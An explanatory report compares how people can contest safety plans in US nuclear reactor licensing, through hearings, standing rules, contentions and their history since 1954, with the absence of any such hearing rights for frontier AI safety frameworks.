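# Public hearings and intervenor rights: hazardous-facility licensing compared with frontier AI

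## What it means to contest a safety plan

A safety plan sets out what could go wrong with a hazardous technology and how its operator will limit the danger. Companies write such plans before they build nuclear reactors, run large chemical works or release the most capable AI models. To contest a plan is to put a specific objection to it before a body that has to answer, usually a regulator, a panel of judges or a court. People who live near nuclear sites in the United States have had a legal way to do this since 1954, and European law gives the neighbours of hazardous plants a different kind of say. The people whom a powerful AI model might harm have no equivalent, although some laws now require its developer to write a plan.

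Suppose a power company applies to build a reactor ten miles from a resident's house in Tennessee. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors, posts the application online, where she can read it. About 30 days after accepting the application for review, the NRC's staff hold a public hearing as near the site as they can. US law requires this "mandatory hearing" for certain reactor applications even if nobody objects. The Federal Register's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) describes the current format. The hearing allows up to three hours of questions and comments, with each speaker getting five minutes at a time, and people then have two weeks to submit anything further in writing. The staff answer questions where they can and take comments into account in their review "as appropriate".

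An outsider's stronger option is a contested hearing, a trial-like proceeding in which she can dispute the application. The NRC announces the chance to request one in a formal notice, such as *Tennessee Valley Authority; Clinch River Nuclear Site, Unit 1; Construction Permit Application*, which concerned a reactor in Roane County, Tennessee. Under a rule that took effect on 3 December 2026, she has 60 days to file a petition for the most complex applications and 45 or 30 for simpler ones, according to an investment newsletter article, *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (Gayed, 2026).

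The petitioner must meet two requirements. She must show standing, the legal right to bring a challenge, and here her address is enough because the NRC presumes standing for people within 50 miles of a proposed reactor. She must also offer at least one valid contention, a specific objection for the NRC to decide. The NRC's *Public Involvement in Hearings* lists what a contention needs: a precise statement of the disputed point, the facts or expert opinion behind it, references to the supporting documents, and enough information to show a genuine dispute with the applicant on something that matters to the licence. Preparing all this in two months is difficult for a private citizen.

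If the licensing board, a panel of legal and technical judges, admits her contention, she becomes an intervenor, a person or group other than the applicant and the regulator's staff that is a party to the case. She can then present evidence, and the board must decide. Under the new rule, it has 135 days to do so in the most complex cases, barring extraordinary circumstances. If she loses, she can petition the NRC's commissioners and then a federal court. Individuals have tried to intervene, including Epstein (2026), who asked in *Eric Joseph Epstein’s Petition to Intervene and Hearing Request* to contest changes to the licence of the former Three Mile Island Unit 1 in Pennsylvania, which its owner has renamed the Crane Clean Energy Center.

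Now suppose the danger is an AI model. A man living anywhere in the world hears that a developer is about to release a model with advanced hacking skills, and he fears what people will do with it. He can probably read the developer's frontier AI safety plan, also called a "safety framework", which explains how a developer of the most capable AI models will assess and limit severe risks. California requires large developers to publish one. They must also report critical safety incidents to a state office, and the state's attorney general can impose civil penalties, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. None of those duties gives him a hearing, a right to evidence or a ruling.

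A member of the public can complain. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its safety plan by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the plan required. A representative of the state attorney general told Fortune (2026) that the department was committed to enforcing the state's laws. The group could not compel the department to do more.

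Someone already injured by a model can sue its developer. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), drafted for a San Francisco court, alleges defective design, failure to warn and negligence. But such a suit starts from one person's injury, and the safety plan comes up only afterwards, if at all.

### Five levels of involvement

The resident's options and the man's differ mainly in what someone is obliged to do in response. Public involvement has roughly five levels, ranked by that obligation.

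| Level | What the person can expect in return | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Being informed | Sight of the document | A developer posts its frontier AI safety plan on its website |
| Commenting | A chance to speak or write | A resident speaks for five minutes at the NRC's hearing near the site |
| Being consulted, with a duty to take account | Consideration of the public's views before the decision | An authority in an EU country weighs neighbours' opinions before it permits a new high-hazard chemical site |
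| Being a party | Rights to evidence and a ruling on the objection | A licensing board decides an intervenor's contention about a reactor's cooling system |
| Going to court | A judgment on whether the public body acted lawfully | An intervenor asks a federal appeals court to set aside a reactor licence |

Commenting differs from being consulted in what can happen if the authority ignores what people said, though the two can look the same at a public meeting. Under the NRC's 2026 policy, staff judge what to do with a comment. Where a statute requires an authority to take account of the public's views, failing to do so breaks the law, and someone may be able to challenge it in court. Even then, the authority need not agree with anyone, and it can weigh many objections together and reject them in one paragraph. A licensing board has less freedom because it must decide each contention that it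 has admitted and that is still in dispute.

Participating at the higher levels is also more demanding. Anyone can talk for five minutes, but a contention needs documents and often an expert. The NRC defends its new early hearing partly by pointing to a 1957 study in which congressional staff wanted the public to be able to give its views early, without the burden of seeking a contested hearing. The limited appearance is an intermediate option, in which someone who is not a party makes a statement at a contested hearing and takes no further part.

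The levels depend on one another. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that only parties to an NRC licensing case may ask a court to review the licence under the statute that governs such appeals, as SCOTUSblog's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* records. The licence was for a store of up to 40,000 tons of radioactive waste in west Texas, and the challengers were the state and a private company. Submitting comments had not made anyone a party, as the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' organisation, notes in its digest of the ruling. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that the challengers had had "ample opportunity" to raise their concerns and try to intervene, as Bloomberg Government's *Justices Back Temporary Texas Nuclear Waste Storage Site* (2025) reported. A resident who only comments may therefore unknowingly give up the chance to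 challenge a licence in court.

Standing usually decides who can do more than comment. US courts have required a real injury, one that has happened or probably will, and an interest of the kind that the statute protects. The NRC's *The History of Nuclear Regulatory Commission Standing and Contention Admissibility Standards* illustrates the second requirement with a law concerned only with safety, under which a purely aesthetic objection would not count. The NRC's commissioners adopted the courts' test in 1976, although they were not required to, because they thought that their proceedings benefited from opponents with something to lose. Once admitted, an intervenor may press any admissible contention that could stop the licence, even if it is unrelated to the injury that gave her standing. For instance, a neighbour who fears radiation might argue about the company's finances.

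The last level is judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. Judges normally examine whether the regulator followed its statute and procedures and had adequate reasons, rather than deciding afresh whether a reactor is safe. Judicial review requires a public decision, which creates a difficulty for AI before any question of standing arises. California's law requires a developer to publish a plan and comply with it, but no official approves the plan or licenses the model, so there is no approval for a court to review.

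### Who writes the plan and who rules on the objection

In the older regimes, as in AI, the operator writes the safety case. A reactor's prospective owner writes the licence application, including the analysis of possible accidents. The operator of a high-hazard chemical site in the EU writes a safety report to demonstrate that it controls the risks of a major accident. An AI developer writes its own frontier AI safety plan. The practical reason is that the operator knows the installation best and has to run it, but it also has the most to gain from a favourable account.

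The contents of the AI plans are now fairly settled. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares the plans of twelve companies and identifies nine recurring elements. The central element is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and so need stronger protection. Nine of the twelve plans have such thresholds. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, for example, if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The most common concerns are biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. Most plans describe when the company will test its models and how it will try to bring out their full abilities. Eleven cover the protection of the model's weights, the trained numbers a thief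 would need to run it, and all twelve cover safeguards on the model in use. Nine state conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. All twelve address oversight and explain how the company may revise the plan.

The regimes differ in who else may test the safety plan and who must rule when an outsider says it is wrong. At the NRC, staff engineers review the application, an intervenor can challenge it with evidence, and judges whom the NRC describes as independent decide the point. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, The Midas Project read OpenAI's plan as requiring protections against a model that deceives its makers or sabotages safety research, once the model reached the "High" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI called this a misreading, though it conceded to Fortune that the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to its own safety report, released along with the model,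 where it had written that the extra protections applied only when high cyber risk came together with long-range autonomy. The company that wrote the rule therefore also interpreted it. OpenAI may well have been right about what it had meant, but nobody had to choose between the two readings and give reasons, as a licensing board would have had to do for a reactor licence.

Outsiders also lack information. In a 2009 licensing case about a proposed third reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, the applicant wanted petitioners to prove that an accident was likely enough to threaten them. The licensing board observed that when petitioners file, the only analysis of accident probability is the one in the application. The NRC's history of its standing rules quotes the board's conclusion that a probability test at that stage would deny people the chance to "put to the test the applicant's claims".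 Petitioners would have to accept the company's numbers to win the right to question them. The same problem could arise with AI, where the developer runs many of the important tests on a model before anyone outside has used it.

### The case for public challenge and the case against

Supporters argue first that opponents find mistakes. An applicant's engineers and a regulator's staff often share training and assumptions, and both have reasons to want the review finished, whereas an intervenor is looking for flaws. But the NRC's 2026 policy statement called a further formal check on its staff's work unnecessary, citing a mature industry of 94 operating reactors and nearly 70 years of regulatory experience. The NRC was discussing mandatory hearings and left the right to seek a contested one unchanged, but the same reasoning applies to both, since an amateur is less likely to add anything the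 better the official review is. This argument is weaker where no expert agency reviews the plan before the product is released. Even then, an outsider's objection is worth little if the outsider cannot follow the technical material, and AI companies hold much of that material internally.

The argument from fairness is that people who bear a facility's risk deserve a hearing, even if their objections turn out to be wrong. A reactor's electricity serves a whole region, but an accident would do the most harm to people nearby, who did not choose the site. With AI, the mismatch between benefit and risk could be wider, since a victim of a cyberattack or an engineered disease may never have used the model that helped cause it.

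Hearings can also affect a decision's legitimacy, meaning the public's acceptance that it was properly made. The NRC's commissioners wrote in 1976 that public participation was a "vital ingredient" in the full consideration of licensing issues and in public confidence. But people who spend months on a case and lose may trust the regulator less afterward, particularly if they suspect that the outcome was never in doubt.

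The main complaint on the other side is delay. A finished power station earns nothing while it waits for a hearing to end, and in 1981 the NRC's commissioners warned that such waits could cost billions of dollars. The new rule sets a target of 262 days from the hearing notice for finishing the most complex cases. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) quotes the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that the rule preserves public participation while making hearings more efficient. Although 262 days is quick by nuclear standards, an AI developer might have replaced the model in question before the ruling came.

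The hearings themselves also cost money. The NRC estimates that applicants, petitioners and the agency together spend $59.9 million a year on contested cases, and it expects the new rule to cut that to $46.5 million, according to Gayed. In March 2026 the agency proposed to end discretionary intervention, its practice of occasionally admitting people who lack standing but might contribute something. It argued that weighing the requests took resources and did not materially affect outcomes, according to Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), a law firm's summary.

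Critics also worry about who takes part. A procedure that requires experts and lawyers favours organised interests, which may not be representative of the public. Oil and gas operators were among the opponents of the Texas waste store. A business might use a safety hearing to delay a competitor, and a campaign group might use one to fight a technology it would oppose however safe the plant was. The NRC's commissioners told licensing boards in 1981 that having fewer resources than others did not excuse a party from its obligations. This rule applies equally to every party, but it is hardest on local residents who must fit a hearing around their jobs.

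The last objection is that a party's right to evidence can cover documents that would help a saboteur or a competitor. Licensing boards can show sensitive documents to the parties under confidentiality orders. It is less clear that this would work for AI, because the most useful evidence about a frontier AI safety plan might be the detailed results of tests on whether a model can help a novice make a weapon, and a single leak of those results could not be undone.

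## Nuclear hearings in the United States, 1954 to 1989

The right to contest a reactor licence dates from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which first allowed private companies to build and run reactors. Section 189a required the regulator, then the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), to grant a hearing on request to any person "whose interest may be affected by the proceeding" and to admit that person as a party. The AEC also promoted nuclear power. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) describes the AEC, the electric utilities and the congressional committee that oversaw them as three groups with a shared interest in the status quo. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975.

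Licensing had two steps. A company needed a construction permit, for which it submitted a preliminary design, and then an operating licence once the reactor was nearly finished. Opponents could ask for a hearing at either step, but by the second step the company had spent most of the money.

The Act required "a hearing" but did not specify what kind. The AEC chose to run hearings like trials, with sworn testimony and cross-examination, and later maintained that the Act required this. As the NRC (2004) explained when it revised its procedures, AEC officials thought that trials would settle complex safety questions better, make the public more confident in the result, and help the agency rebut the suspicion that its enthusiasm for nuclear power influenced its safety decisions. Relying on Supreme Court decisions from the early 1970s, the NRC concluded in 2004 that the Act had never required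 trials. An intervenor's right to cross-examine the company's experts had therefore rested largely on the agency's interpretation of the Act.

### Why Congress made hearings mandatory

In January 1956 a consortium of utilities applied to build Fermi 1, an experimental type of reactor called a fast breeder, in Newport, Michigan. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported privately that it lacked the information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. Bowen, Ponangi and Burns (2023) recount in *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* that the AEC refused to give Michigan a copy of the report and offered one to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy only on condition of confidentiality, which the committee would not accept. In June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told the Joint Committee that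 he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony, although his agency was still reviewing the application. The AEC issued a provisional permit in August by a vote of three to one.

Several trade unions objected and sought to intervene. When the AEC granted a motion to intervene in October, it released the experts' report, which neither a state government nor the committee had been able to obtain on acceptable terms. But construction was already under way during the hearing. John Jennings, the president of a paperworkers' local and one of the intervenors, told Congress he worried that if the company spent $40 million and the AEC then found the reactor unsafe, the AEC might let it run anyway because of the money. The unions' case reached the Supreme Court, which ruled in 1961 that the AEC could issue a construction permit before it had resolved every safety issue.

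Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the joint committee, had meanwhile introduced a bill to make the experts' reports public and to require a hearing on every power reactor application, even if nobody objected. He wanted the AEC to "do its business out of doors". The committee's staff thought an uncontested hearing would probably take a day or so, which seemed minor when an application already took at least six months to prepare and process. The AEC's general counsel, William Mitchell, warned that a legal requirement would be hard to repeal even if it stopped being useful. The AEC muted its objections because Congress had paired the hearing requirement with government indemnity for reactor accidents, which the agency wanted. The combined bill became law in September 1957.

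The AEC read the new law as requiring a hearing at both licensing steps and on any significant amendment, and usually only the applicant and the agency's own staff took part. Harold Green, a former AEC lawyer, called the result "time-consuming, expensive futility". In 1962 Congress limited the mandatory hearing to construction permits and authorised three-member licensing boards to replace single examiners. In an uncontested case, the board decided only whether the staff's review had been adequate. It did not weigh the evidence afresh, so the safety case was seriously tested only if someone opposed the application.

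### Calvert Cliffs and Vermont Yankee

Until the 1970s these hearings were mostly about radiation. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions, but the AEC's rules let licensing boards ignore environmental questions that no party had raised. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland sued, and in 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had to weigh the environmental costs itself.

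The ruling required the AEC to review every reactor that was operating, under construction or awaiting a permit (Cohen, *Innovation and Atomic Energy*, 1979). The backlog was so large that Congress let the agency issue temporary operating licences for about a year without an environmental review. New applications needed an environmental impact statement, a comparison of costs and benefits, and an analysis of whether the region needed the power.

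This last requirement gave intervenors a new kind of argument. At the hearing on Nine Mile Point 2, a reactor in New York, the Environmental Defense Fund argued that energy conservation might make the plant unnecessary. The licensing board heard evidence and then ruled the subject outside the scope of the hearing. The AEC overruled the board, partly because a court would probably have done so otherwise. The board then considered conservation and still approved the reactor, reasoning that if demand fell short, the utility could close older, less efficient plants. Shortly afterwards, the utility delayed construction by a year because demand for electricity had fallen unexpectedly.

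The Supreme Court limited this kind of judicial pressure in *Vermont Yankee*. *The Story of Vermont Yankee* (Metzger 2005) traces the case to 1966, when a company applied to build a reactor in Vernon, Vermont. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, objected that the AEC had not properly examined the waste from the reactor's fuel. The AEC covered this waste in a general rule for all reactors, without allowing opponents to cross-examine its experts. In 1976 an appeals court found the procedure inadequate, and the NRC stopped issuing reactor licences for three months. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1978. It held that judges could not make an agency follow more elaborate procedures than the law required, and that courts had "only a limited role" in reviewing nuclear policy. It also upheld the agency's refusal to study energy conservation in a Michigan case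 where intervenors had raised the subject without developing it.

*Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proceedings* (Hansell 1982), a guide for intervenors by a former assistant attorney general of Illinois, explained that courts would defer to the NRC on technical judgments and on whether the country should have nuclear power. They might reverse it for misreading a law, which was how the opponents of Calvert Cliffs had won. Someone who believed a particular reactor was unsafe therefore had to persuade the licensing board.

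### Pebble Springs and the people without standing

The Act did not define an "interest" that a licence might affect. The NRC's commissioners settled the matter in 1976, in a case about two reactors that Portland General Electric wanted to build at Pebble Springs in Oregon. They adopted the courts' two-part test from *Sierra Club v. Morton*, a 1972 Supreme Court case, and required petitioners to give details of both a real injury and an interest that the statute protects. An academic interest in the subject was not enough, so an engineer in another state who had found a flaw in the cooling system would have failed the test.

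The same decision gave that engineer another way in by creating discretionary intervention, the practice that the NRC proposed to end in 2026. The commissioners listed six factors for boards to consider before admitting someone without standing, along with any other relevant circumstances. According to the NRC's history of its standing rules, three counted in the petitioner's favour:

- how much the petitioner could be expected to help in developing a sound record
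- the nature and extent of the petitioner's property, financial or other interest
- the possible effect of the board's order on that interest

The other three counted against admission:

- whether the petitioner could protect the interest by some other means
- how far the existing parties already represented it
- how far the petitioner would inappropriately broaden or delay the case

A person without standing usually had little to show on the second and third points, so in practice a request had to rest mainly on what the petitioner knew. The commissioners encouraged this, writing that permission should come more readily to someone who could contribute significantly on substantial issues that nobody else would properly raise. In return, a board could limit discretionary intervenors to the issues they had specified.

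Discretionary intervention soon had critics inside the NRC. James Tourtellotte, an NRC lawyer, complained in 1981 that licensing boards admitted too many people this way without explaining why. He called their standards "vague, if they exist at all". A task force he chaired proposed abolishing discretionary intervention in 1982, and the NRC asked for public comment on the proposal in 1984 but did not adopt it. The agency later also made it easier for neighbours to intervene, by presuming that people living within 50 miles of a reactor had standing.

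### Shearon Harris and its 500 contentions

A petitioner also needed an admissible contention, which was not hard to produce until the NRC tightened its rule in 1989. The older rule required "reasonable specificity". A board checked whether the petitioner had stated the contention specifically enough and given a basis for it, and whether an individual licensing case was the right place to decide it. The board could not ask whether she had any evidence or was likely to be right. Boards held people without lawyers to even lower standards of clarity. Some petitioners copied contentions from cases about other reactors.

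The operating licence case for Shearon Harris, a plant in North Carolina, became the standard example of what could go wrong. Intervenors proposed 500 contentions, and the board admitted 60 for discovery, the stage at which the parties must answer each other's questions and hand over documents. After two years of negotiation, the parties litigated about 10. They had already begun to spend time and money on the other 50 or so.

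The NRC took such cases as evidence that its boards were admitting frivolous contentions. Many of them probably were frivolous, but we can't tell from the numbers alone why the 50 disappeared. Some may have had no substance, while others may have ended because the company gave a good answer or changed something. Ehrlich (1979), in *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, noted that the parties often resolved interventions informally. He thought observers therefore tended to understate both the delay intervenors caused and the safety benefits they brought.

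Boards could also apply the same rule more strictly. The Carolina Environmental Study Group raised 223 issues against Duke Power's McGuire plant in the early 1970s, and the board allowed about a dozen into the hearing.

Tourtellotte wanted petitioners to support each contention with facts or expert opinion from the start, a requirement the NRC eventually adopted. B. Paul Cotter, the chief judge of the licensing boards, disagreed about the cause of the problem. Petitioners had to file contentions before the NRC's staff had published their safety evaluation, and he thought most disputes over admissibility arose because judges had to rule on an incomplete record. He proposed a later deadline and more power for judges to dismiss hopeless claims. The NRC adopted a version of the dismissal power but kept the early deadline, arguing that a safety hearing should test the company's application, not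 the staff's work.

Proving a contention cost much more than getting it admitted. Steven Ebbin and Raphael Kasper estimated in their 1974 book *Citizen Groups and the Nuclear Power Controversy*, which Cohen cites, that full participation in a construction permit case cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Intervenors at Vermont Yankee asked for $25,000 to take a minimal part in one side issue of an operating licence case, but the agency did not fund intervenors. Those who could not afford a lawyer might lose their case before it was heard. In the case about Duke's Catawba plant, the Carolina group agreed to an expedited hearing without legal advice, then found it could not present the journal articles on radiation it had collected. The board replied that it had warned the group to find a lawyer.

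### What intervenors won

Cohen's study is the most systematic account of the results of this effort. She examined the published decisions on 116 reactor units whose owners had applied for construction permits between 1966 and 1974. Of the 92 permit cases that ended before 1977, 18% had no opponent and 33% had a major one, meaning a well-funded group. She sorted the disputed issues into six kinds and recorded how each dispute ended. She then used a regression, a statistical method that estimates the separate contribution of each factor, to see which issues were associated with longer waits for a permit.

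| Kind of issue | Rulings against intervenors | Estimated effect on licensing time, in months (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy of the environmental review | 21 of 25 | +6.4 (3.4) |
| Cooling and other environmental effects | 14 of 22 | −2.2 (2.9) |
| Safety in normal operation | 20 of 24 | +0.5 (3.3) |
| Accidents | 18 of 18 | +11.2 (3.5) |
| Quality assurance, evacuation and security | 14 of 14 | +7.1 (3.2) |
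| Conduct of the hearing | 21 of 40 | −3.7 (2.9) |

The baseline, a 1966 application with no intervenors, took about 15 months. Cases in which intervenors raised accidents took about 11 months longer, even though the intervenors lost every ruling on the subject. Licensing boards held that these objections challenged the agency's general regulations, which nobody could do in an individual case. But the boards usually let the parties discuss the issues before ruling, and the agency's staff reviewed those issues more carefully. Cohen concluded that the delays came mainly from the agency's uncertainty about reactor safety.

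Cohen's results count against the theory that intervenors stalled cases with legal manoeuvres. Disputes about the conduct of the hearing arose in 94% of the contested cases with a major intervenor, but they were not associated with much longer cases, as they should have been if such tactics were the main cause of delay. The sample was small, and Cohen warned against using the exact figures for prediction. Her method also cannot establish whether arguments about accidents slowed cases or whether reactors with harder safety problems attracted more of these arguments.

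When intervenors did win, they typically got more monitoring, extra tests or minor changes. Cohen found that intervenors had a negligible effect on the design of the reactor they were contesting. Cohen's doctoral thesis, *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants* (1979), estimates that the delays associated with some kinds of intervention raised a plant's cost by up to 10%. On this evidence alone, the hearings seem to have achieved too little to justify their cost.

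But the figures omit some important effects. Many intervenors objected to emergency core cooling systems, which keep a reactor's fuel from overheating if it loses its normal coolant. They lost their individual cases but contributed to new rules that applied to every commercial plant. Consolidated Edison closed its Indian Point 1 reactor rather than pay for the new equipment. Another utility moved a planned reactor away from Newbold Island, in the Delaware River, after a contested review found that too many people lived nearby. When Hope Creek, the replacement site, was under review, a member of the public pointed out that boats carrying liquefied natural gas frequently passed it.

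Hansell gives two more examples. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started in the room where the control cables spread out, intervenors revealed that the design had only one such room, although the utility had said there was a backup. In Oklahoma, intervenors drew attention to a permit that would have let the Black Fox plant release radioactive material into a river three miles upstream of a Tulsa suburb's water intake. Hansell was writing to help intervenors, so he had reason to choose flattering cases. But in 1974 an appeal board, which reviewed licensing boards' decisions for the AEC, came to a similar view, writing that many substantial safety and environmental issues had been "raised in the first instance by an intervenor".

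Hansell also argued that the prospect of cross-examination made the NRC's staff more thorough. This is plausible, but the effect would not appear in a count of wins and losses, because there would be no ruling on a problem that the staff fixed before the hearing.

The Bailly plant in Indiana shows how hard it can be to decide who won a licensing dispute. Intervenors argued that building the plant would alter the groundwater and damage the neighbouring Indiana Dunes lakeshore. The AEC rejected the argument and granted a permit after 45 months. The case went through several appeals, one reaching the Supreme Court, and construction stopped more than once. The opponents lost in court, but the utility eventually cancelled the plant because demand had weakened, costs had risen and more people were questioning a site so close to Chicago. The litigation may have given those pressures time to build,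 though nobody can say what the utility would have done without it.

### What caused the delays

Reactors took longer to build as the years went by. According to figures from Quirk and Terasawa's *Nuclear Regulation* (1981), quoted in the NRC's history, reactors that entered licensing in 1965 took an average of five years and nine months to begin commercial operation. The average was just over seven years for those that entered in 1968, and was forecast to exceed twelve for those that entered in 1970. Quirk and Terasawa concluded that intervenors lengthened the process on average, but thought the regulator had balanced the interests of utilities, intervenors and the public fairly well.

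These figures cover construction as well as licensing, so they cannot be used to isolate the effect of hearings. Ehrlich tried to isolate it in the Congressional Budget Office study. He compared actual dates with target dates for 24 reactor projects that had recently received construction permits and for 84 reactors under construction in August 1977. He then assigned each delay to a cause, telephoning utilities and the NRC when the records were unclear.

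Licensing took an average of 10 months longer than the 21-month target. The most common cause was disagreement between the NRC and the company over safety or environmental questions, such as the reliability of the emergency cooling system or the geology of the site. Ehrlich attributed about six months of the delay to these disagreements and about six to public participation. The two partly overlapped because an intervenor's question could prolong the NRC staff's review.

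The delays were much longer once construction had begun, and most had little to do with the regulator.

| Cause of delay during construction | Average months per reactor |
|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of demand for electricity | 7.1 |
| Difficulty raising money | 5.0 |
| Government, including the NRC, courts and referendums | 5.0 |
| Problems managing the project | 4.7 |
| Labour | 1.0 |
| Materials | 1.0 |
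| Unknown | 2.3 |
| Total | 26.1 |

The NRC accounted for only about two of those months, including the design changes it ordered during construction. The two phases together had about 36 months of delay. Even if intervenors caused all six months that Ehrlich attributed to public participation, those months would be about a sixth of the total. This calculation is rough because the two samples contained different reactors, and many of those under construction would face further delays before they were finished. Ehrlich estimated that about two-thirds of all delay would persist whatever Congress did to the licensing process.

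Sorting delays by cause takes considerable judgment. A utility whose need for a reactor had become less urgent had little reason to hurry a hearing, so falling demand could cause a delay that was attributed to the hearing. Uncertainty about licensing could also have deterred lenders and appeared in the records as a financing problem. Ehrlich thought this was a minor factor, citing an analysis by New York's utility regulator that found no difference in price between the securities of utilities that used coal and those that used nuclear fuel.

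Shearon Harris illustrates the difference in scale. It became notorious for two years of negotiation over contentions, but Ehrlich had already found that lower demand forecasts had delayed the four reactors then planned for the site by an average of 54 months.

Uncontested cases could be slow too. Forked River in New Jersey waited 37 months for a construction permit, and the agency spent 26 of them assembling a licensing board. Nobody contested the Tennessee Valley Authority's Hartsville plant either, but its permit took 32 months. Government auditors considered about seven of those months unnecessary and blamed slow paperwork, a late start to the hearing and the three-month halt that followed the *Vermont Yankee* appeal. That halt resulted from a lawsuit over other plants, so intervention could delay even reactors that no intervenor had contested.

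Estimates of what a delay cost also varied. Ehrlich estimated that each extra month of licensing cost $8.9 million for a large reactor, but $6.1 million of this was inflation in construction costs. Cohen objected that a company could largely offset inflation by investing the money while it waited. Without inflation, the estimate falls to about $2.8 million.

Hearings became a bigger problem after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. The NRC stopped issuing licences while it reconsidered its safety programme, and intervenors had new questions. The commissioners issued their 1981 warning about the cost of waiting because, for the first time, companies might finish some reactors before the operating-licence hearings ended. Even so, a House committee concluded that year that the real causes of slow construction were technical difficulties, trouble raising capital and "plain old mistakes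 by utility management". *Uranium Triangle* notes that scholars still disagree about how far regulation explains the rising cost of reactors.

### Byron and Shoreham

When Hansell published his guide in 1982, the NRC had never refused a utility a licence for a nuclear power plant. In January 1984, a licensing board denied Commonwealth Edison an operating licence for its plant at Byron in northern Illinois, where the first of two reactors was nearly finished. Intervenors had argued that the company did not properly supervise its contractors, and the board agreed that it could not be confident in the plant's construction. This was a quality assurance issue, and intervenors had lost all 14 rulings on such issues in Cohen's sample.

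The company appealed the refusal, and in May the appeal board told the licensing board to hear more evidence, including the results of a large programme to reinspect the contractors' work. The licensing board was satisfied and authorised the licence in October. The intervenors had failed to stop the reactor, but in less than a year after the refusal they had used the ordinary hearing process to make the company prove in public that its builders had done their work properly.

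The Shoreham reactor, on Long Island in New York, never operated commercially. The Long Island Lighting Company spent more than $5 billion on it, and opponents fought it from the construction permit onwards. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required plans for evacuating people near a reactor. Suffolk County decided in 1983 that no evacuation could work, because the island is long and narrow and its roads were already congested. The county refused to take part in emergency planning, and the state's governor, Mario Cuomo, supported it. The company wrote its own plan, and years of hearings followed over whether it could work without the local government's help.

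The NRC granted the company a full-power licence in April 1989, but by then the company had already agreed with the state to close the plant, which never went into commercial operation. The hearings had prolonged the dispute enough to affect the outcome, but the opponents' main advantage was the support of a county and a state, which most intervenors lacked. At Byron, the opponents had depended on persuading three judges that the applicant's evidence was inadequate.

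## Nuclear hearings in the United States since 1989

In August 1989, four months after it licensed Shoreham, the NRC adopted a stricter test for contentions, much as Tourtellotte had wanted. The agency still uses that test to decide which objections get a hearing. It made the hearings less formal in 2004 and set deadlines for them in 2026.

Suppose the Tennessee resident thinks a flood could disable the reactor planned ten miles from her house. The NRC's staff docket the application, meaning they accept it as complete enough to review. Her time to file a petition starts when the hearing notice appears in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal.

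### Standing and the 50-mile presumption

Under the test that the NRC adopted from the courts in the Pebble Springs case, a petitioner normally has to describe a concrete injury, connect it to the licence and explain how a ruling in her favour would prevent it. The 50-mile rule, known as the proximity presumption, exempts nearby residents from this requirement. A local group can rely on the address of a member who has authorised it to represent her.

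The presumption covers construction permits, operating licences and changes to a plant that have an obvious potential to harm people beyond the site. For smaller hazards, the distance is shorter. In 1995, for example, the commissioners accepted a group with a member who lived about half a mile from a research reactor at Georgia Tech in Atlanta.

Later in 2009, the commissioners upheld the Calvert Cliffs board's refusal to make petitioners show that an accident was likely. The applicant had argued that the presumption was out of date because courts had begun to ask how probable an injury was. The commissioners reasoned that people within 50 miles face a realistic threat if the reactor releases radioactive material. The presumption therefore depends on how much harm an accident could do at a given distance, and the parties can argue about the accident's probability at the hearing.

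In a 1992 case involving Envirocare, a company that disposed of radioactive waste in Utah, a licensing board held that a grievance shared about equally by all citizens, or a large class of them, does not give anyone standing. A taxpayer who dislikes the country's policy on nuclear waste would therefore lack standing. But people can have standing even when many others face the same danger. About 17 million people lived within 50 miles of the Indian Point plant, north of New York City, and each of them could have claimed standing in a case about its licence because an accident could reach their home. This is harder to show for a hazard with no fixed location, such as an AI model.

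### The 1989 contention test

The resident's harder task is to write an admissible contention. The 1989 rule, as the NRC rearranged it in 2004, has six elements.

| What the petition must contain | How the resident might meet the requirement |
|---|---|
| A specific statement of the issue | The application underestimates the highest flood that could reach the reactor |
| A brief explanation of its basis | The company's calculation leaves out the failure of a dam upstream |
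| A demonstration that the issue is within the scope of the case | The company is asking to build at this site, and the flood risk belongs to the site |
| A demonstration that the issue is material to the decision | The NRC must find that the plant can withstand floods before it grants the permit |
| Supporting facts or expert opinion, with references | A hydrologist's report calculates a higher water level |
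| Enough information to show a genuine dispute with the applicant | The petition cites the page with the company's estimate and explains the error |

If the application omits something the law requires, she can identify the omission instead of disputing a page. Either way, she does not have to prove her case at this stage. The board decides only whether there is something to argue about, but it will not accept an expert's bare assertion that the company is wrong. In 2001, the commissioners described the rule as "strict by design".

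The Union of Concerned Scientists, a research and advocacy group, challenged the rule in court, objecting that petitioners had to file before the NRC's staff had published their safety and environmental reviews. Cotter had made the same complaint about the older system. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1990 but allowed for a later challenge if the agency applied it unfairly in a particular case. A petitioner can still add a contention after the deadline if she bases it on new and materially different information and files promptly.

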